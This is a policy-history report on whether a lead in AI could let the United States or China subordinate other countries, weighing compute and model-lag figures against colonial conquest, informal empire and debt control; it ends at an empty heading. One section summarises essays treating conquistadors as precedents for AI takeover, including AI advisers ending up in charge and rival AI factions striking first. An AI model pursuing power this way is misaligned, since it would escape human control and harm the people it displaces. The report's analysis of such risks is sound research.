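# Could a Lead in AI Let One Country Subordinate Another? The Evidence from Earlier Technological Hegemony

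## What is claimed, and what would count as subordination?

Countries that led in an important technology have often gained power over countries that lacked it. European states with ocean-going ships and better guns seized land on four continents. Industrial Britain shaped the trade and finances of countries it never annexed. For four years after 1945 the United States was the only state with atomic bombs. Politicians, officials and AI researchers now ask whether a country that falls behind in AI could end up under the political or economic control of the country that leads.

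Only the United States and China are serious contenders for that lead, and either could lose, while all other countries are already behind. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters (linked chips that train and run AI models), China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had roughly 10 percent.

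People in this debate use its main terms loosely, so this section defines them. A technological lead is a gap in what two countries can build or do, measured either in capability or in the time the follower needs to catch up. A country has technological hegemony when its lead in key technologies lets it shape the choices of many others. Dependence is reliance on a foreign supplier, lender or market that would be hard to replace. A country can be dependent for decades without anyone exploiting its dependence. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something or do harm. A country is subordinated when an outside power has lasting control over a whole area of its policy and it cannot end that control without unacceptable harm.

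### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that whoever loses the AI race comes under the winner's control. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, came close to saying this in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that circulated widely in the technology industry and in government. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage", and writes that in the race towards it "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

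This claim draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated post on the idea and its history, describes it as an unstated assumption in much writing on AI policy.

The term requires more than the strong claim does, since a country could lose control of its foreign policy to Washington or Beijing while the rest of the world went on much as before. It also requires more than military terror. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may take far more than the power to threaten destruction. Several states have had that power since the 1950s, and none of them governs the world.

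Bostrom distinguished the ability to dominate from the willingness to do so. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires both in its definition: an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues developing. An actor could dominate in this sense without a war, for example through a treaty that gave one joint project control of advanced AI and imposed harsh penalties on defectors.

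Most doubters think AI will matter a great deal but doubt that developing it first settles the contest. Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, argues in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, and will probably follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, the United States may be no better able to keep it than it was to keep the atomic bomb to itself. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count the race to build the most capable model as only one of five. The others include putting AI to use in the armed forces and in the economy. Mallaby, in *The AI Trilemma*, likewise suggests that the outcome may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work.

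These objections weaken the case for a quick American victory more than the case that the United States could lose. Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could win the race to the frontier and still cede economic and military leadership to Beijing. Their warning concerns hegemony, which China would gain through factories and exports.

The weak form of the claim is that the losing country becomes dependent and must defer. Its best-known advocate is Carney, the prime minister of Canada. In *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), he said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, financial infrastructure and supply chains as weapons, and that one cannot believe in mutual benefit "when integration becomes the source of your subordination". On AI, he wanted Canada and other democracies to avoid a forced choice "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the companies that own the largest data centres). Segal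 adds that such companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

Carney uses "subordination" more loosely than the definition above. The speech mostly describes dependence and a great power ready to exploit it. Carney also doubts that the exploitation can last forever, since allies who feel squeezed will "diversify to hedge against uncertainty". Segal is less sure that they can. If frontier models (the most capable at a given time) keep demanding huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI speeds up the making of better AI, then middle powers (states with wealth or influence but no leading models of their own) may never catch up. Much of the disagreement about the weak claim is over whether a country that resents its supplier can find or build another.

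### Five outcomes

A country's relationship to the leader in AI can range from liking its software to being ruled by a foreign governor. The scale below divides this range into five outcomes of increasing severity. It is a working tool for this report, not an established scale in the literature.

1. Influence. The leader shapes what others choose without threatening anyone. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have found customers abroad, and by Wang's account some of them are American technology companies.
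2. Dependence. A country, or its industry, relies on something foreign that it could replace only at great cost. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia's chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that relays reporting by The Information.
3. A coerced concession. Under threat, a government gives up something specific. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on digital services, and two days later Ottawa announced that it would rescind the tax.
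4. Subordination. An outside power controls a whole area of policy, and the country cannot get out. In November 1956 Hungary's government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and within days Soviet tanks had overthrown it.
5. Direct rule. The outside power governs. Britain ruled most of India through its own officials from 1858 to 1947.

Most arguments will be about the middle of the scale, and the Moonshot case shows why the steps need to stay separate. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, if they host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. So Washington did harm by exploiting a real dependence, but Parekh reports no demand that Beijing could meet to get the chips back. The rule is an attempt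 to hold a competitor back rather than make it obey, and it has brought China no nearer to a concession.

Threats alone do not count either. Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney's speech to World Economic Forum* noted that, when Carney spoke, Trump was threatening allies with tariffs and pressing to acquire Greenland from Denmark. That is attempted coercion, and it reaches the third step only if somebody gives way. The fourth step differs from the third in breadth and duration. Canada lost one tax but kept the power to set its others. If Ottawa had to clear every tax on technology companies with Washington, year after year, and stopping would do Canada too much harm, that would count as subordination.

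### Three kinds of loser

The claim means different things for different countries, and the evidence for one kind of loser says little about another.

The hardest case is a nuclear-armed rival of the leader, which would be China if the United States wins, the United States if China wins, and Russia either way. Such a state can devastate an attacker. For the strong claim to hold against it, AI would have to remove that ability, or let the leader outgrow it so far that its weapons no longer protected what it cared about. No one has ever disarmed a nuclear power by force. The evidence is mostly arguments about future capabilities, and the nearest precedent is the early Cold War.

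A rich ally of the leader, such as Canada, Japan or Britain, has little reason to fear invasion by it, but does have reason to fear losing market access, military protection, and the leader's chips and AI models. The long record of trade disputes and alliance politics is informative about this risk. Rich allies are mainly a feature of an American lead, however, because the United States has dozens of treaty allies, many of them wealthy, while China's one formal defence treaty is with North Korea. If China took the lead in AI, Japan and Canada would be allies of the loser, and China would have no alliance with them to preserve.

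Another case is the poor country that buys the leader's technology. Kahl and Mitre argue that American strategy follows the market and therefore favours wealthy partners, and that China has filled the gap across Africa, Asia and Latin America with "good enough" AI systems and subsidised infrastructure. These buyers can least afford to build a substitute, though some can bargain with one supplier by threatening to buy from the other. The useful evidence for their case comes from loans, network equipment and technical standards, where Chinese and American firms have been competing for years.

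### What would have to be true

For a lead in AI to end in subordination, five conditions must hold together. The gap must be large, and it must last. The leader must be able to use it against the target without losses it cannot bear. The target must be unable to replace what the leader withholds, to retaliate, or to find another patron. Finally, the leader must want control. The weak claim does not require all five, since a country can depend on a supplier that has no wish to control it.

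If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent, because a big enough gap would make coercion easier and escape harder, and might also tempt a government that had not previously considered ruling another country. The chance that all five hold therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap.

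In late 2026 the United States is ahead of China by months in models and by a large multiple in compute, the chips and data centres that AI runs on. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that as of December 3, a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a composite index 93 days earlier. The lag is longer in hacking ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated from satellite images and chip sales that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest, holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90 percent range: 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the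 capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap between the two countries' leading chip designers is wider still. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

None of these figures measures national power directly. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Chinese developers have trained on its chips, so the ratio between the two companies overstates the difference in what the two countries can use. The significance of a lag in months also depends on the speed of progress. If some capability doubles every six months, a follower six months behind has half of it. If it doubles every month, the same follower has one sixty-fourth. Even a three-month lag could therefore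 matter a little or a great deal, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether AI progress will ever be that fast.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gap will last. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag in hacking ability of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But by Parekh's account, researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek think the general gap could widen to nine months, from three to six, if American companies fully stop others from training on their models' outputs. In hardware, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computation per unit of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

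A country gains little control over others from a technological lead it cannot use. Kahl and Mitre complain that American security agencies get the newest AI models late and buy them slowly. Using the lead also hurts the country that holds it, whether through retaliation, a lost market, or a customer who never comes back.

For now, the target seems to have better alternatives for models than for chips. A government that lost access to American models could download a Chinese one, but it would still need chips to run it. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model in July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to *China's open AI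 strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). The target has more options outside AI. Carney could list twelve trade and security deals on four continents in six months, as well as a new partnership with China.

There is least evidence about the will to control others. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026), in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, that it is hard to call the contest a race when the two countries want such different things from AI. As the White House's lead official on AI, David Sacks defined an American win as 80 percent of the world using the American "tech stack" of chips, data centres and models, and a loss as 80 percent using China's. On the scale above, that is an ambition for influence and probably for dependence. His definition does not include running other countries' affairs, although a government that supplied 80 percent of the world could threaten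 many of its customers if its aims changed.

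## When has better technology led to conquest?

By 1914 Europeans ruled, or had at some point conquered, 84 percent of the world's land, including Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States (Hoffman 2015, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*). Hoffman gives a figure of 35 percent for 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun in Britain and had not reached the rest of Europe. His own recalculations for that year range from 36 to 51 percent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia they really controlled. So large parts of the conquest came both before and after the arrival of steamships and machine guns.

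### Which countries Europe colonised

In *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, a 2012 working paper, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein try to explain statistically which countries Western Europe colonised and when. They knew of no earlier attempt to do so. Their sample has 111 non-European countries, home to 95.4 percent of the people outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of these countries between 1463 and 1937. The other 19 include China, Japan, Iran, Turkey and Thailand.

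The economists suspected that the societies most like Europe around 1500 were best able to keep Europeans out. They measured early development by the number of centuries since people in the territory took up farming, an index of how long and how fully states had governed it up to 1500, and an index of the technologies in use there in 1500, such as writing, ploughs, steel and firearms. They also recorded the sailing distance from western France, any overland distance, latitude and the local potential for malaria.

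The technology index is the closest test of whether a technological gap invites conquest, and it provides only weak evidence that it does. When the model includes geography and disease but not the other two development measures, higher technology in 1500 is associated with a lower chance of colonisation. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if there were no real relationship, chance would produce a pattern this strong up to one time in ten. The result for state history is no stronger, while early farming is significant at the 1 percent level. With all three measures in the model, only farming remains individually significant. Farming may not have mattered more than technology, however, because places that farmed early also tended to have states and advanced technology, and it is hard to separate their effects in a regression on 111 countries.

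The paper scores its models by pseudo-R-squared, which in its usual form is 0 if a model does no better than giving every country the same odds and 1 if it predicts every case perfectly. The development measures alone score 0.247, geography and disease alone score about 0.5, and all the variables together score 0.564. The two groups of variables overlap, so adding early development to geography and disease improves the prediction only a little.

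Even these scores depend on few cases. Guessing "colonised" for all 111 countries would be right 83 percent of the time. Only 19 countries escaped colonisation, and the model uses eight variables to estimate what protected them. When Ertan and colleagues left out five countries of the Levant, which France and Britain took over only after the Ottoman Empire fell, the score for early development alone rose from 0.247 to 0.451.

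The coding also understates how many countries lost their independence. The list of 19 never-colonised countries is a fair record of which ones escaped European governors, but nine of them were ruled by Russia or Japan. Seven are former Soviet republics, which count as never colonised because their conqueror was Russia. The other two are Taiwan and South Korea, which Japan ruled. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay note that the later version of the study codes neither China nor Thailand as colonised. For China, that is true only in the sense that Britain forced treaties on it without annexing it.

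Technology does better at explaining when colonisation happened. Among the 92 colonised countries, a higher score on each development measure goes with later colonisation, but only technology remains significant, at the 5 percent level, when all three are in the model. The full model accounts for 46.5 percent of the variation in timing. Among the 62 colonised countries of Asia and Africa, however, the three development measures together explain only 6.8 percent, so much of the pattern probably reflects differences between the Old World and the Americas. The study also measures how advanced each society was in 1500, not the gap between it and its conqueror at the time of conquest. Japan and the Ottoman Empire, for example, were close to Europe's level in 1500 but well behind it by 1850.

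The second half of the working paper finds no direct effect on today's incomes from having been a colony or from the date of colonisation, once the models account for institutions and for the share of the population descended from Europeans. This does not show that conquest did little harm to the conquered, since most of today's income in Australia or the United States goes to the descendants of settlers.

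The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman 2016), adds instrumental variables, which are meant to screen out hidden common causes. It also estimates jointly whether and when a country was colonised, because only countries that became colonies have a date. The finding on early development held after both changes. Distance, latitude and disease still predict colonisation, but those results depend more on which countries are in the sample. The evidence for early development is therefore firmer than it was in 2012, but it still does not separate the effect of technology from the effects of states and farming.

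### Guns, allies and quinine

Historians disagree about how much technology explains Europe's expansion, and part of the disagreement is over what counts as technology. Hoffman credits what he calls the gunpowder technology. He includes firearms, armed ships and fortresses, but also swords, pikes, drill, supply and administration, since he wants the term to cover "everything that made victory more likely". A definition that wide makes his thesis hard to refute, but it leaves out diplomacy, which his critics emphasize.

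Hoffman's explanation of why Europe pulled ahead is more original. Gunpowder came from China, and armies in Asia and the Middle East used it expertly. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, an earlier working paper of his, argues that European rulers were locked in a winner-take-all tournament, which gave them reason to spend heavily on better weapons, while rulers elsewhere had much less reason to do so or to catch up. In a Caltech interview, *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he explains that a ruler who spent more was more likely to win and also got more chances to learn from mistakes on the battlefield. Because the states were small and close together, each could copy a neighbour's better ship. On this account, no European state kept a lead over the others for long, but their rivalry put them all ahead of the rest of the world.

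The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Myths of military revolution*, replies that European expeditions overseas lacked the features of this revolution. Wars in Europe involved huge armies and musketeers who fired volleys while protected by pikemen. The forces sent to Asia, Africa and the Americas were tiny and almost never fought that way. He argues that before industrialisation, Europeans expanded because they won local support and allies, and above all because they deferred to the strong states they met. Portuguese, Dutch and English merchants in Asia often needed a ruler's permission to open a trading post.

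Hoffman's argument is more convincing for the sea and the coast before 1750. The Portuguese took the port of Malacca in 1511 although the defenders outnumbered them nearly twenty to one, and used pikes to turn back war elephants. In 1568 their fortress there held out against a besieging force ten times the size of the garrison and its allies. But such a garrison controlled little land beyond its walls, and Sharman's emphasis on deference to the great Asian empires of the time seems right. Even coastal positions were not always safe. In 1650 the ruler of Oman took his country back from the Portuguese, one of several expulsions by Asian powers that Ertan and colleagues mention.

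India after 1750 fits neither account neatly. The East India Company won Bengal, its first province, through betrayal. At Plassey in 1757, the Company's Robert Clive beat the much larger army of Bengal's ruler after making a deal with its commander, Mir Jafar, who held back a large part of the troops. The Company won most of its other provinces through organisation and money. Indian bankers lent it money, Bengal's taxes paid for more wars, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India and was backed by a navy that no Indian state could match.

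The best guide to nineteenth-century conquest is the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981), which stresses steamboats, quinine and quick-firing guns. Europeans had traded on the coast of tropical Africa for roughly four hundred years without ruling much of the interior, largely because malaria killed them. About a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger in 1841 died. In 1854 a steamer went up the same river with its crew taking quinine daily, and all the Europeans aboard survived. Ertan and colleagues also find in their data that malaria delayed colonisation but did not make it significantly less likely.

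### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to Wikipedia figures cited in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). By those figures, about 99% of his soldiers were Mesoamericans, many of them from cities that resented Aztec rule. Spanish technology still mattered a good deal. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, where archers in canoes could trap an army on the causeways, so Cortés had thirteen armed galleys built to clear the water. After the three-month siege, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took over the whole region.

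In 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 167 men and no native allies, surprised and defeated an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. He extorted a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, then killed Atahualpa. Hoffman attributes the victory mainly to horsemen with swords and lances, and to discipline and experience, since over half of the men had probably fought Native Americans before. In 1536, 190 Spaniards with some local help held the city of Cuzco through a year-long siege by more than 100,000 Incas. But Inca rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572.

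Disease may explain part of Spain's success. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed the Aztec king months before the city fell. In Peru, an epidemic killed an earlier Inca ruler and helped set off a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond identifies that epidemic as smallpox spreading overland from Spanish settlements. Hoffman doubts that smallpox could have reached Peru before Pizarro, and adds that in Mexico it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. He also argues that the native population would have recovered from epidemics alone, but did not because the Spanish forced survivors to work away from home and took women into their own households.

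His other objection is that Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity, so disease cannot explain why the conquerors were Europeans. That is right, but it does not tell us whether 167 men could have brought down a healthy and united empire, and we cannot test that. The Aztec and Inca empires already had deep internal divisions when they fell. Their states were well organised, but that did not save them from the Spanish, who had steel and horses when they had neither.

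### Omdurman and Adwa

Fighting in Africa at the end of the nineteenth century shows that a much wider technological gap could lead to conquest, and that the weaker side could close the gap by buying weapons.

In the 1880s an Islamic movement whose leader called himself the Mahdi took most of Sudan from Egypt, which Britain by then controlled. In 1883 his followers destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 under a British officer. In 1885 they captured Khartoum, and Britain withdrew. To retake Sudan, General Kitchener had a railway built across the desert to supply his troops and brought gunboats up the Nile. At Omdurman on 2 September 1898 he had about 26,000 men with magazine rifles, artillery and Maxim machine guns. Some 50,000 Mahdists attacked across open ground. They had thousands of rifles, but many had been captured years earlier and lacked good ammunition. About 11,000 Mahdists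 were killed, while Kitchener lost fewer than 50 men. Britain then ran Sudan's government until the 1950s.

Equipment decided this battle more completely than any in Mexico or Peru. Kitchener's lead in firepower meant that he did not need powerful allies, but he still needed local recruits, and about two thirds of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese.

On 1 March 1896, an Italian army of roughly 17,000, including thousands of Eritrean soldiers, marched on the Ethiopian forces at Adwa. Emperor Menelik II had around 100,000 men, most of them armed with rifles. He had spent years buying weapons from French and Russian suppliers and from Italy itself, which had hoped to use him as a client. The European powers had agreed in 1890 to restrict sales of modern firearms across much of Africa, but as long as they were rivals, someone would sell to Menelik. The Italian columns lost contact with one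 another in the mountains overnight, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one by one. Some 6,000 of the invaders died and about 3,000 were captured. That October, Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence.

The two battles differed in more than weapons. Menelik outnumbered the Italians by about six to one, while the Mahdists outnumbered Kitchener by two to one, and Italy was a poorer power with a worse plan. But Kitchener would probably not have lost so few men against an army with rifles like his own. The spread of modern weapons kept Ethiopia independent for forty years. Then Italy returned with aircraft, poison gas and several hundred thousand troops, and Ertan and colleagues record Ethiopia as a colony for five years from 1936. Ethiopia had bought one generation of weapons but, unlike Japan over the same decades, had not built the industry to make the next.

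### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology or more power than everyone else combined. His first two examples are Cortés and Pizarro, whose technology was better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so. They had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and fought among themselves. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men. Neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted ports rather than empires, so his case is weaker evidence about ruling a country than the other two.

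In his June 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that conquest depends mainly on getting people to obey. An invader wins a small fight, gains allies, and uses them to win larger ones. He thinks experience was the key difference, since the Spanish had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and Pizarro could learn from Cortés, while the Incas had no such practice. The AI equivalent might be a war between ordinary people and people with AI advisers, in which the advisers end up in charge. A later post, *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, considers rival AI factions. A faction that waits grows stronger but risks letting another strike first.

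All of this concerns AI systems seizing power for themselves, so it applies only partly to countries. The United States or China would start with far more than 500 men. But its targets would know a great deal about it, would know what happened to Atahualpa, and, unlike the Incas, could ask another great power for help.

Readers first objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. He added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. He reasoned that the empires would still have been vastly stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards even if epidemics had cut their strength by 90 percent. That holds only if a society that loses most of its people keeps a tenth of its strength. It may keep much less if the dead include its commanders and farmers.

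Selection is the more serious problem. People remember Cortés because he won. Kokotajlo denies picking convenient cases, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But he says he found Afonso by looking for a third story like the first two. When asked in the talk about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had been sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led one of them. In 1528 he took about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and four of them eventually reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central state, adopted horses and held off the Spanish for the whole colonial period. In 1578 the king of Portugal invaded Morocco, where he was killed and his army was destroyed.

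Counting the failed expeditions lowers the estimated odds of conquest, but not to a negligible level. If one expedition in three could bring down an empire of millions, each expedition was a serious threat. The failures also suggest that, besides steel, the successful expeditions needed an emperor to capture and subjects or neighbours who wanted him removed.

About six months before the conquistador essay, Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a lead would have to be. He argued that in the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could probably have conquered them. Omdurman gives this some support, since many of the losing side's rifles were a generation old. If AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years, or as little as about four months, might be enough. He later found a mistake in the part of his argument about keeping such a lead. If the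 leader has a fixed stock of secret ideas and everyone begins to innovate ten times faster, rivals need only a tenth of the time to match it. Leads measured in months therefore shrink as progress speeds up, unless the leader makes most of the progress itself.

He stood by the estimate that conquest in the industrial era required a thirty-year lead. On that estimate, a three-month lead, about what American laboratories have over Chinese ones in late 2026, would be enough only if technology were advancing about 120 times as fast as it did then.

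## How did industrial powers control countries they did not annex?

Kitchener's army went to Sudan to impose British rule, but in many other places Britain got much of what it wanted without governing. Its warships forced governments to open their ports, or its investors lent them more than they could repay. Foreigners then had a say in tariffs or the use of tax revenue. Historians call this informal empire, meaning control of another state's policy without annexing it.

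The term "informal empire" became central to imperial history through Gallagher and Robinson's *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953). *The Imperialism of Free Trade* argued that Britain's empire extended well beyond its colonies, and compared counting only the colonies to judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Most historians at the time believed that Britain had lost interest in empire in the mid-nineteenth century because free trade seemed to make colonies pointless. By 1880 Britain had built up £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire.

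Gallagher and Robinson summed up British policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". On their account, Britain first used its power to open a market to its goods. In 1808 its navy carried the Portuguese royal family to Brazil to escape Napoleon, and two years later Britain extracted a treaty under which its goods paid a lower tariff in Brazil than Portugal's own. Once trade had grown, the local landowners and merchants who profited from it defended the conditions it needed, so Britain seldom had to intervene again. Britain turned to annexation when these methods failed, for example because a local government collapsed or a rival power moved in.

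Critics object that much of this was ordinary influence. *Informal Empire* (Attard 2022), a history of the term, finds that the main dispute was over how broadly to define "empire". H. S. Ferns, a historian of Argentina, found Britain "not guilty" of imperialism there because he thought imperialism required control through political power. John Darwin, who built on Gallagher and Robinson's work, described informal empire as the most influence Victorian governments could exert, rather than the most they wanted. Gallagher later preferred to speak of a British "world system".

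The critics are right about Argentina, which depended on Britain but was not controlled by it. Its leaders welcomed British trade and capital because they profited from them, and when the country defaulted in the early 1890s, Britain did not send a fleet to collect the debt. Gallagher and Robinson also list countries that refused free trade. The United States put tariffs on British goods even though its cotton-growing South depended on British trade, and Russia rejected free trade altogether. Britain could not force free trade on either of them, though it could on China.

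### China after the First Opium War

Before 1839 the Qing dynasty confined European sea trade to the port of Canton and to a guild of licensed Chinese merchants. British traders paid for much of their tea with the proceeds of Indian opium, which China had banned. In 1839 a Chinese commissioner seized and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and Britain responded by sending a military expedition.

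British sailing ships could already beat Chinese war junks at sea, and steam let the British fight their way up the rivers too. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that belonged to the East India Company, needed only about six feet of water, carried two heavy guns on pivots, and could tow large warships against wind and current. In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, cutting the main route for southern grain going to Beijing. Five weeks later, with the fleet off Nanjing, Qing officials signed a treaty.

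The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain Hong Kong and an indemnity of 21 million silver dollars. It opened five ports, ended the guild's monopoly and promised a fixed tariff. Further agreements in 1843 set the tariff at around 5 percent for most goods and put British subjects accused of crimes in China under British officials and British law, an arrangement known as extraterritoriality. They also contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave Britain any privilege that China later granted to another country. The United States and France obtained similar treaties in 1844. From then on China could not offer one power a trading privilege in return for help without giving the others the same privilege. A second war, which ended in 1860, forced China to open more ports and let foreign ships trade on the Yangtze.

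The foreign-run customs service began as an emergency measure. In 1853 rebels took the walled city of Shanghai and the Qing customs officials fled. The next year the British, American and French consuls agreed with the local governor that foreign inspectors would assess the duties. The Qing government found that this produced more money than its own officials had collected, and extended the system to the other treaty ports. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, headed the service for nearly half a century as an employee of the Chinese state. The service became a tool of foreign creditors after China lost a war with Japan in 1895 and pledged customs revenue against loans to pay the indemnity. When the dynasty fell in 1911, the service's foreign head began to bank the revenue himself and gave the government only what remained after payments on foreign debts.

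China had lost the power to set its own tariff, to try most foreigners on its own soil, and to keep foreign ships out of its ports and the Yangtze. The emperor still appointed officials, taxed land, commanded armies and judged his own subjects. He could also buy foreign weapons, and from the 1860s his officials built modern arsenals and shipyards. China was subordinate, as this report defines the term, in tariffs and in jurisdiction over foreigners, because leaving the treaties meant risking another war. It recovered control of its tariff only around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943.

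Britain still sold less in China than it had hoped. Gallagher and Robinson concede that two wars did little to produce new customers or break down China's economic self-sufficiency. The wars also strained Chinese society, which the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 nearly tore apart. Britain regarded the weakness of the Qing as an embarrassment and ended up supporting the government it had defeated, because it wanted someone in Beijing who could keep the treaties.

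### What happened to countries that could not pay

Debt could also lead to foreign control, though most defaults did not. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005), in *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, counted 43 defaults by governments between 1870 and 1913. Twelve of them, or 28 percent, brought what they call a supersanction, in which a foreign power used or threatened force or took charge of the debtor's finances. In another six, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land, and the remaining 25 led to neither outcome.

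The twelve supersanctions varied in severity. Four countries, Venezuela and three Central American republics, faced gunboats or the threat of them. In December 1902, for example, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports, which forced its president to agree to arbitration two months later. The other eight countries, among them Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Greece and Tunisia, lost control of customs or other revenue, often for decades. By these figures, fewer than one in five defaults led to foreign financial control.

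Creditor governments imposed supersanctions selectively. Mitchener and Weidenmier find that these typically fell on countries with strategic or military importance to a creditor power. The debtor's strength also mattered. Several American states stopped paying British bondholders in the 1840s, and Mississippi never resumed, but Britain did not try to take over its finances.

### Egypt, 1863 to 1882

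Egypt was legally an Ottoman province, but its ruler, the khedive, governed it largely as he liked. Ismail, who came to power in 1863, borrowed in Europe to build canals, bridges and roads and to remodel Cairo. The country's foreign debt quadrupled in less than twenty years. In 1875 he sold Britain his shares in the Suez Canal for about £4 million, but he still defaulted in 1876.

Foreign control then grew in stages. In 1876 the khedive set up a debt commission, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, whose European members received certain taxes directly and passed them on to creditors. Later that year he accepted one British and one French controller to supervise all of Egypt's revenue and spending. In 1878 he had to take a British finance minister and a French minister of public works into his cabinet. When he dismissed them the following year, Britain and France had the Ottoman sultan depose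 him and replace him with his son Tewfik.

Egyptians resented paying for this, and the army resented the cuts that came with it. In 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi led a revolt of officers, which grew into a movement for constitutional government. An Egyptian assembly claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget that did not go to creditors, and the controllers objected. In July 1882 the Royal Navy bombarded Alexandria. In September a British army destroyed Urabi's forces at Tel el-Kebir in about an hour, although the Egyptians had American rifles and German artillery.

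Historians disagree about why Britain invaded Egypt. Gallagher and Robinson describe mixed motives, including control of the Suez Canal, the bondholders' money and fear that France would act first. Mitchener and Weidenmier cite Niall Ferguson's suggestion that Prime Minister Gladstone's own large holding of Egyptian debt played a part. The canal was probably decisive, since it was Britain's shortest route to India and most other defaulters had no comparable asset. But the debt had brought foreign officials to Cairo, and their presence helped provoke the revolt that Britain invaded to suppress.

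Gladstone's cabinet meant to restore a friendly government and leave, but it had crushed the state that would have had to govern afterward. "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government," Gladstone wrote. British troops stayed in Egypt until 1956. The creditors did well, as Egypt's debt fell from ten times its tax revenue to five times within about a decade, and the interest rate on its new loans roughly halved.

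### The Ottoman Empire, 1875 to 1914

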